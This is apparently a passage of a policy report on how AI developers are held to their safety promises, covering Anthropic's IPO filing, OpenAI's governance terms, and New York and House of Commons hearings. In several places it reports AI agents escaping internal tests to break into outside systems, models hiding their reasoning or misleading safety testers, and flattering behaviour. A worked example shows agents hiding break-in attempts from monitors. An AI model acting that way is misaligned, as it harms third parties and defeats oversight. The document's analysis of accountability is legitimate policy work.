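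Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that this structure could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Anthropic still priced its shares above the projected range, perhaps because investors admire the mission or because they doubt it will cost them much.

### How OpenAI's arrangement differs

OpenAI began as a charity. To reorganise its profit-making business, it had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because both supervise charities. In October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California allowed the reorganisation on certain terms. The business became a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

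The main safety terms were:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's usual risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.
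- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

On paper, the first term is stricter than anything in Anthropic's public benefit form, because OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore lost sales when they consider a danger, while Anthropic's directors may weigh the two against each other. Public officials also oversee OpenAI's promises, whereas Anthropic was never a charity and relies on its trustees and shareholders.

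But Anthropic's trustees are in some ways more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, which gives it more money for its charitable work when OpenAI sells more.

Fortune (2026) describes a paper that prefers Anthropic's structure, though not because Anthropic has resolved the conflict between mission and profit. One critic told the magazine he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if it kept the share price down.

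The terms have had mixed results in their first year. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but despite the rule about ignoring profit, it did not switch on its monitors before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were in an internal test. Bonta's lawsuit over the attack rests on a separate consumer law, so it may never test the agreement he signed.

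### Does the filing bind Anthropic to anything?

David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that its capabilities could outpace safety. The 93 pages contain a great deal about what might go wrong, but a reader would find it hard to name an experiment that Anthropic must stop as a result.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing describes harms only as risks to the company. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing their skills because of it. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else.

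Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. His proposal would modestly extend this reporting duty and seems worth adopting, but without an outside check the reports could easily become another long list of warnings.

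The best reply to the critics is that disclosure has legal consequences. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction had few consequences for Anthropic until its officers and directors had to sign a filing about it. Anthropic rightly warns investors that its public statements on risk "may be used against us in litigation". If one of its agents escaped and shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen this kind of accident. The filing would help the customer who mixed bleach and descaler much less, because its warnings about harmful answers are so general.

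Anthropic has also turned down money. Nolan reports that it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

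Anthropic's refusal to serve one customer is evidence that the company will give up revenue for a principle, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a dangerous model. Refusing one customer costs much less than withholding a product from all of them, and the refusal may have attracted other customers and staff.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went well beyond the prospectus. He wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is weak support for Amodei's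 statement.

Investors who lost money could win a lawsuit over his statement only by proving that it was seriously misleading and that he knew this or was reckless about it. Courts often dismiss such broad assurances as too vague to rely on. Shareholders also have little incentive to enforce a promise to put safety before profit, since they usually earn more if the company breaks it, at least until something goes badly wrong.

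## Company witnesses in the United States, from the Senate in 2023 to New York in 2026

Shareholders have little reason to hold a developer to its safety promises. Legislators can question its staff about them in public, often under oath.

### Altman in the Senate, 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. He asked for a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent experts to audit whether models met safety standards.

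Altman was vaguer about liability. He said that developers, the businesses that build on their models and the people who use them all bear some responsibility, and that how to divide it was an important question. He did not think Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's words, was the right framework. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting injured people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so. The Raine family sued OpenAI two years later, and the company denied liability.

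On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". (The EU's AI Act does not actually make developers wait for approval before they release a language model.)

Cruz's wording invited that answer, but Altman was now rejecting something close to his own 2023 proposal to license the release of powerful models as well as their development. He explained that some policy was good, but that the more he had learned about how the world works, the more he feared regulation going too far. He may have meant it, but by then OpenAI also had much more to lose from a delayed launch, and the new president opposed strict rules.

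### How the companies came to New York

In September 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited the leaders of five developers to a hearing on the risks of AI, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. No chief executive came. Menin said in a CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan (2026) that Meta agreed in late September to take part, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear.

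The New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models, on 28 September. The next day, Elon Musk signed the White House accord that makes each company responsible for its own safety. SpaceX told the council that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend its hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin said the council would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX then agreed to testify to the council's technology committee on 16 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

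The other four companies testified under oath by video on 5 October. Logan Graham runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta work on policy (Chen 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a page where the civic technology group BetaNYC has published the full record.

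### Can you put a number on catastrophe?

Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer said that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

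That was a little harsh. A city should close a bridge that has even a 1% chance of collapsing tomorrow, so an engineer who can't say whether the chance is 1% or 20% has still given useful advice. But before the bridge reopens, an engineer has to show that the chance is far below 1%. Dwyer said that she didn't know the figure for AI and that 1% would be too high. Those two statements alone weren't enough for her to tell the council that OpenAI's current work was acceptably safe. For that, she would need the "extremely strong case" for each model, and the council could have asked to see one.

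The other three witnesses did not give a number either. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, Graham said that Anthropic had worked for four years on measuring risks, including those from biology and cyberattacks, and found the work intricate. He added that the company publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. Anyone can check this by reading the reports. Cahill, who gave the council the least to check, said that Meta's safety system has several layers and that he did not want to be imprecise.

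Friend declined, saying that the science is not rigorous enough to put precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. She is right about the science. A developer can estimate how often a filter fails by attacking it thousands of times, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

In 2023, Dario Amodei nevertheless put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, counting human misuse of AI as well as failures of the models. This was a personal judgement, and Graham could hardly have sworn to it as Anthropic's finding. But a developer's leaders use such judgements to make decisions, whether or not science supports them, so the council had good reason to ask what they were. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic", which she called "troubling at best".

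### Would a failed outside test stop a release?

Menin then asked the witnesses to commit under oath to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe.

Dwyer's commitment is weaker than the one Menin asked for. An outside laboratory might find that a new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, while OpenAI's own staff think the test was badly designed. OpenAI would then have to hold the model back under Menin's version, but could release it under Dwyer's. OpenAI has dismissed a worrying result before, saying the tests were flawed when a researcher reportedly found signs of a "high" persuasion risk in GPT-4o after its launch.

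A developer could fairly refuse to give every outside group a veto, since some tests are bad and some testers may want to stop all releases. It could still promise to publish any failed test and explain why it was going ahead with the release. The White House accord, which OpenAI had signed six days earlier, does not require this.

Dwyer also said that third parties and the American and British governments already help with OpenAI's evaluations, and that the company had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports her claim about delays. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process. According to the Wall Street Journal's Dugan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all supported outside evaluators. Menin's question was about what happens when the evaluator and the company disagree, and these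 statements don't settle that.

### Who is liable for serious harm?

Menin also asked who would be legally liable if a model caused deaths or serious financial loss, and grew frustrated at the lack of direct answers, according to Ya Libnan. Only Google gave a fairly clear answer on whether it would accept liability if an out-of-control model hurt people, according to *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*, an article in World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper.

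Friend told the council that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". The principle is sound for fraud or hacking, where a person uses a model to commit a familiar crime. It does not settle who pays when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, or when a clinic's software gets a dose wrong and three companies contributed to the error. In 2023 Altman had called the division of responsibility an important question, and his industry still had no agreed answer.

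OpenAI could have honest reasons to avoid the question. It is a defendant in cases about deaths, and any lawyer would tell its witness to say nothing that a jury might hear as an admission. Liability also depends on the facts and on the state where the injury happens. But Menin could have got a useful answer by asking a narrower question, such as whether OpenAI would stop using contracts to make its customers pay for faults in its own models.

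She did ask one such question when she told the witnesses to raise a hand if their company held insurance against a catastrophe of this kind. Nobody raised a hand, and she then asked whether the public would end up paying.

Silence from policy staff is weak evidence, because they may never have seen their employer's insurance policies. Anthropic's prospectus, published three weeks later, is stronger evidence. Securities law gave the company a reason to disclose the problem, and it wrote that it doubted even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. So the answer to Menin's last question is probably yes, at least for the largest disasters.

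### "Some bad things"

The day before the hearing, Politico published an interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Menin asked the witnesses why the public should accept that. According to Dugan, the companies answered that safety measures mattered and that they did not accept the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer said some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible.

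Altman's remark is less shocking than it sounds. People accept thousands of road deaths a year because cars are useful, and a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would have to refuse many harmless questions. His remark is also compatible with Dwyer's claim that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, if he meant ordinary harms rather than disasters.

But many harms are worse than a rude reply and less severe than a catastrophe. A teenager's suicide, for example, would fall well short of a catastrophic risk under the state laws, which set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Neither Altman nor Dwyer said which side of the line it belongs on.

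The comparison with cars also leaves out who carries the risk. Drivers get most of the benefit of driving and share the danger, and the law makes them buy insurance for the people they hit. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions, was not using the product. A developer that asks the world to accept some bad things should at least expect to pay for them, but the witnesses said very little about this.

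### Is self-regulation enough?

OpenAI gave its clearest answer here. According to ABC Color, Dwyer accepted that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe, and said that OpenAI supported specific regulation for frontier models. This is closer to Altman's position in 2023 than in 2025, though supporting regulation is much vaguer than asking for a licensing agency.

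Graham told the council that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a part in it. Friend wanted a comprehensive federal framework, citing national security. These positions could lead to opposite results for New York, because a federal law might override whatever the city passed. Meta's witness backed some safeguards, three weeks after Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have the incentive to be careful.

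Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected Public Advocate, asked the companies which safeguard they would "push back the hardest" against, and why. *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), a press release from his office, gives his question but not their replies. Almost any company can support regulation in general, so one that named a specific safeguard it opposed, such as a shutdown power or a right to sue, would have told legislators more than another statement of support.

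### The dismissed researchers

The Wall Street Journal had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Asked about this, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for that reason. According to Dugan, Dwyer said she did know that OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation.

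She may well have been telling the truth. But having a policy against retaliation doesn't mean a company follows it, and the council had asked about a particular decision. OpenAI chose its witness knowing that the story had just come out. It could have sent someone who knew the answer, or promised to supply it in writing.

The company may have a defence, because an employer can usually punish staff for leaking secrets, and a researcher who posts details of a security flaw could help attackers. Whether California's whistleblower rules protected these people would depend on what they shared and with whom.

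### What the former employees added

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic in September, testified in the council chamber. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely. They answered the questions their old employers had avoided.

Coxon said it was "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%, that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. But he has no better record of past catastrophes to count than Friend does, so her objection applies to his estimate as much as to any the companies might have given. Council members should not have treated him as more reliable just because he was willing to answer.

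Coxon's evidence about how the companies work deserves more weight, because he saw it himself. He called them "extremely reckless" and said they still had a start-up's habit of moving fast and fixing things later. Dwyer and Graham said that safety came first. In OpenAI's own timeline of the attack on Hugging Face, agents reached the internet in May and testing was still going on in July, which fits Coxon's description better than Dwyer's. One company's worst summer doesn't prove that the whole industry is reckless, but Anthropic's own break-ins, which it took months to disclose, also support Coxon's description.

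Coxon also told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", as quoted in The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This is too strong, since millions of people use these models every day and mostly get what they ask for. It is hard to dispute the narrower claim that we do not yet know how to control systems much smarter than people, since Anthropic's head of alignment says the company has no plan for them yet.

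Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and slower development at the frontier. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he can't know first-hand how it handled this year's accidents. Turner responded to the argument that caution would let China win. He said there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building their own adversary, a misaligned AI that might one day be more powerful than China. If he is right, winning the race would not make the country safe. People who think alignment is nearly solved will still worry more about China, and a city council can't settle that disagreement.

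Unlike the company witnesses, all three could speak without protecting an employer. But people who resign in alarm are not a random sample of staff, and many of their former colleagues have looked at similar evidence and stayed.

### What an oath adds

In New York, a witness who knowingly lies under oath about something important commits perjury. The threat of prosecution discourages false statements of fact but has almost no effect on predictions, opinions or answers of "I don't know". If Dwyer's claim that OpenAI had delayed releases were false, investigators could show that from the company's records.

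OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models four days before the hearing but did not tell the public until 23 October. It would have been worth asking Dwyer directly whether training had resumed. Dwyer would have had to reveal that it had, or say on the record that OpenAI had sent a witness who didn't know.

The main weakness of the answers in New York was that three of the four witnesses were policy staff, who explain their company's decisions but do not usually make them. Dwyer can say that OpenAI won't release an unsafe model, but she won't be in charge on launch day. In Sydney the next day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer made a more specific promise, to notify victims immediately, and he had more power to keep it.

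The record is still useful because every answer is now public and can be checked against video. If a later model causes harm and it emerges that OpenAI thought the chance of that harm was 1% or more, the victims' lawyers can quote the company's own witness calling that level unacceptable.

### The council's ten bills

The council held the hearing partly to get the companies' views on ten bills. It had formally introduced only two of them, on AI's effect on civil service jobs and on fake images of politicians, according to World Journal. The proposals that matter most to developers, as Shore News Network and World Journal describe them, are:

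- Nobody could sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an independent third party had validated them and a human could shut them down. The penalty would be up to $25,000 per violation.
- People harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system could sue a company that had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Somebody whose complaint led the city to collect money from an AI company could receive 25% of it.
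- The city would protect employees and some contractors who report AI dangers to public health or safety.
- City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

Under the first bill, an outsider's judgement could block a sale, which answers the question that Dwyer sidestepped. The ban would matter far more than the fine, since Anthropic earned $25,000 about every 12 seconds in the third quarter. The bill's effect would depend heavily on who counts as an independent validator and what a model must do to pass. Validation would also cover privacy, performance and discrimination, and a tester who is good at assessing biological weapons risks might not be able to assess those.

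A shutdown mechanism makes sense for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would do little about an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can remove the mechanism. Coxon told the council that such tools may help in the short term but that development of the most advanced models needs to slow down.

The right to sue looks modest because it closely resembles ordinary negligence law. Its value would be in removing doubt about whether a developer owes any duty to strangers. The 25% reward could bring out a lot of information that companies would prefer to keep private, but a quarter of a $25,000 fine is $6,250, which wouldn't persuade many engineers to risk their careers. To do that, the reward would need to cover many violations at once.

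A city also has limited power over a worldwide industry. Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta* notes that the council can act only within its legal authority, and companies would probably argue that the state's RAISE Act bars stricter local rules. In mid-October the council was still considering all ten bills, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*.

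### Congress since then

Congress has mostly heard from the companies in less public ways. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models that are good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was withholding one such model, Mythos Preview, from the public at the time. A private briefing can cover details that would help criminals if published, but voters can't compare what a company said there with what it does later.

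After Anthropic's share sale in November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. More than two dozen sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations during safety tests. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

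Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act. A hearing would let members test the claims by questioning the employees under oath, which is impossible with anonymous quotations. Democrats will have majorities in both houses from January, so they will chair the committees that can issue subpoenas.

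## Company witnesses in the House of Commons, and what the committee concluded

Eight days after the New York hearing, the same four developers appeared before the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had written to them in September. Its chair, Liam Byrne, told them that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers showed that British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future". According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, the MPs planned to examine whether developers should have to submit models to independent tests before release, and whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model.

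Five weeks after the hearing, the committee called for a new law and a new regulator.

### Three panels in one afternoon

*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists three panels of witnesses on 13 October, starting an hour apart. The first panel consisted of the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. It included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Kokotajlo had also testified in New York.

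Company representatives gave evidence next and had to respond to what the researchers had just told MPs. They were Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. The last panel consisted of two senior civil servants and Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models developers choose to give it.

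Commons committees rarely put witnesses on oath. Deliberately misleading one is a contempt of Parliament, but MPs have little practical power to punish it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 also stops British courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings. A victim's lawyer could therefore make much less use of these answers in a London court than of the New York testimony in an American one. The same rule stops a company from suing former employees in Britain over what they told the committee.

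### What the companies meant by "safe"

Duff Gordon cited the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom". LBC reports that Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's released models, "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". But he added that the company was still learning a lot about how people use them, and that AI could do real harm by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

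He saw the most immediate danger in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. That helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws fast enough. If Mythos found 30,000 flaws in a month and the software's owners fixed 20,000, criminals with a similar model could look for the other 10,000.

Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But the evidence showed that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. Suppose a hypothetical model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 5% to 15%. A developer whose limit is a doubling of the beginner's chances would withhold the model, while one whose limit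 is a 20% success rate would release it. Both could truthfully tell MPs that they never release models they consider unsafe.

### Where the companies disagreed

Byrne said afterwards that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, since he wants Parliament to write those rules, but the companies' other statements this year support his account.

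In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules for the largest developers. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, these would include independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out his own principles for legislation in November. Google's witness in New York had asked for a single federal framework, but MPs can infer little from that about what Google would accept in Britain.

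Meta seemed happiest with Britain's current approach, which has mostly relied on existing regulators and voluntary agreements. In February, Sherman told another parliamentary committee that the strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach" and in some respects "a global model", as Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports. Sherman spoke before the summer's break-ins, but in September Mark Zuckerberg was still arguing that developers have enough incentive to be careful.

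TechRadar points out that OpenAI has a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rich company can absorb the cost of independent testing more easily than a small one. That can't be the whole explanation, since Meta would gain the same advantage. One difference is that Meta has built part of its strategy on giving models away, so strict rules on releases that can't be undone could hurt it more.

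### Why employees stay quiet

Former employees told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the fear of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit paperwork to take back shares from departing employees who would not promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the condition.

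Even without such a clause, an employee who owns stock in her company can lose money by criticizing it. If she holds $5 million of stock and her warning cuts the share price by 10%, she loses $500,000 on paper.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already bars employers from punishing workers who properly report a danger to someone's health or safety, and a contract can't forbid such a report. But workers qualify for protection more easily if they report to their employer or an approved official body than if they go to the press. Britain has no frontier AI regulator to receive the report, so an engineer who thinks a test is unsafe may not know which office would understand the complaint.

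The committee wants protected channels for these reports. A new regulator could provide one before using any of its other powers. Staff in Britain would probably benefit most, particularly those at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Engineers in San Francisco would still depend mostly on American law for protection.

### An institute without powers

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and other countries have copied it. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AISI has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in September, and no British regulator can block a model's release.

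The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. For example, a developer could still release a model after AISI concluded that it gives real help with a biological weapon.

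Byrne said senior officials had admitted to MPs that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". More than two years earlier, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models.

The committee wants a separate regulator that takes evidence from AISI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, proposed instead giving AISI the powers it lacks, because AISI already has the technical expertise.

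A legal right of access, which the committee also recommends, would protect AISI's work better than keeping AISI separate from the regulator. Separation does help, because developers let AISI's researchers examine unreleased models partly because those researchers can't fine them, and would be less open with an inspector who could. But if AISI's findings can lead the regulator to stop a release, companies will be cautious with AISI anyway. Two separate bodies would also compete for the same few experts.

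Computer Weekly reports that several existing regulators told the Joint Committee they were held back more by a lack of resources than of legal powers. This is a good argument for funding them, but new law is still needed, because even a regulator with a bigger budget couldn't test an unreleased model if the developer refused.

### What the committee would change

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to close ten gaps in British law. The table shows how the main proposals would move decisions away from developers.

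| Question | Now | Under the committee's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | Each developer decides | Ministers decide, advised by AISI and accountable to Parliament |
| Who checks a safety claim? | The developer, and outsiders it admits | Independent evaluators with meaningful access |
| What happens when a model changes? | The developer decides whether to test again | A material change triggers a new assessment |
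| Who hears about accidents and near misses? | Mostly whoever the developer tells | Reporting is compulsory |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The developer | The regulator can pause training or testing, block a release or suspend a service |

The rest of the ten gaps concern access to models, controls on internal use, irreversible releases, liability and whistleblowers. The committee also wants criminal offences to deter people from misusing AI or enabling others to do so. "Enabling" would need a careful definition, because a researcher who publishes a security tool might enable a crime without intending to.

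Independent verification would fill a gap that this year's accidents exposed. For example, METR and Redwood Research had not checked the repairs that OpenAI said it had made to its monitoring. A regulator could require that check, but it would also have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators. The committee hopes that "AI assurance", the business of testing AI for others, could become a major British export. An evaluator that hopes to win more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should probably choose the evaluator and make the developer pay.

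The committee's economic argument is that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the same point in February, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. The committee calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of an OECD range for productivity growth, from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The bottom of the range would give about £120 billion. Neither figure shows how much of the gain depends on regulation, and bad rules could slow adoption just as distrust could.

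### Testing the duty on one agent

The committee also proposes giving developers a statutory duty to prevent harm. Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that will manage the computers of small British firms and perform a million tasks a day, and the regulator has designated the agent high-risk. The main danger is that the agent breaks into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

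Ministers would first have to decide how much of this risk to accept. For example, they might allow one break-in per million tasks, or about one a day. A limit of zero would ban the product, because no test can show that a break-in will never happen.

The developer would then have to show that its agent stays within the limit. If an evaluator runs N realistic tests and sees no break-ins, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million tests without a break-in. These would cost £3 million at an assumed £1 per test, which a large developer could afford. One break-in during those tests would raise the upper estimate to about 1.6 per million, and the developer would need roughly 1.7 million more tests without another break-in to get back under the limit.

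The developer could make the case with only 30,300 tests, though with slightly less confidence. It could show with 30,000 clean tests that the agent attempts a break-in less than once in 10,000 tasks. It could then stage 300 break-ins and show that its monitoring software catches every one, which suggests that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one successful break-in per million tasks.

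The multiplication is valid only if the software catches real attempts as easily as staged ones. If the agent hides its real attempts and the software misses half of them, the rate could be one in 20,000, or 50 break-ins a day. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so a good evaluator would spend most of its time testing this assumption. A developer checking its own work as a launch date approaches has much less reason to look for a flaw in that assumption.

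The regulator would decide whether the case was good enough, using the evaluator's findings and technical evidence from AISI. The committee says companies are entitled to know what right they have to challenge such decisions. That right matters because an evaluator can be wrong, and a six-month appeal could outlast the model's commercial life.

Developers might still have a duty to do more after meeting the limit, and that duty could be modelled on British workplace law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect outsiders from risks to their health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer that leaves out a precaution has to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose better monitoring would cost £2 million a year and prevent £1.5 million of damage. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer could reasonably argue that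 the monitoring wasn't worth buying, but the workplace standard would probably require it because the cost is only a third more than the benefit.

The proposed reassessments also need a clear trigger. The committee would require a reassessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o mainly changed the model's manner, making it flatter people more. A company could have argued that this was none of the three, although the change was dangerous for some users. The law should therefore also cover significant changes in behaviour.

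### Stopping a model built elsewhere

The committee wants safeguards to apply while a developer is building and testing a model. A duty that began only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

But the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop OpenAI from selling a model to a London bank, but it could hardly enforce an order to pause a test in California. If that test's agents broke into a British hospital's computer systems, the regulator could investigate afterwards, much as Australia did. A power over releases therefore protects British customers better than it protects other people in Britain who could be harmed by tests abroad.

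Google DeepMind would be more exposed, because it does much of its research in London. If Britain could pause DeepMind's training runs but not OpenAI's, Google would have a reason to move them abroad. Ministers could reduce this risk by coordinating with other governments, or by using the power only in emergencies.

Blocking sales still gives Britain some influence. Sherman told MPs in February that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. If the British market is valuable enough, a developer may meet a British rule by improving the model for everyone. If it isn't, Britain may get the model late or not at all, and British businesses would be among those harmed.

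The UK government recently rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models, according to *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. The firm argues that such a switch could work only with international agreement. That is true of shutting a model down worldwide, but Britain can order a company to stop serving British customers without any other country's agreement. To be effective, the order would also have to cover cloud companies that resell the model.

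Some MPs would go much further. A bill introduced in September by Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict work that could lead to it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI able to damage British security by disabling or getting around human authorities. A developer might not know that a model had this ability until after building it, so in practice the ban would depend on how officials restricted the earlier stages of development. The bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill without government backing.

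### Would victims be able to sue?

The committee wants Parliament to clarify who is responsible at each point in the supply chain and to give injured people effective routes to compensation. A duty to prevent harm would not automatically provide such a route. The general duties in the 1974 Act, for example, are enforceable by prosecution, but they give injured people no right to sue.

If Parliament copied that arrangement, the regulator could punish the agent's developer for a break-in, but the firm whose records the agent destroyed would still have to prove negligence. The regulator's findings could help the firm if they showed which precautions the developer had left out. A right to sue for breach of the new duty would help more, especially if the developer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. That right would also bring more lawsuits over accidents that nobody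 could have prevented at a sensible cost, and Parliament would have to decide whether to accept them.

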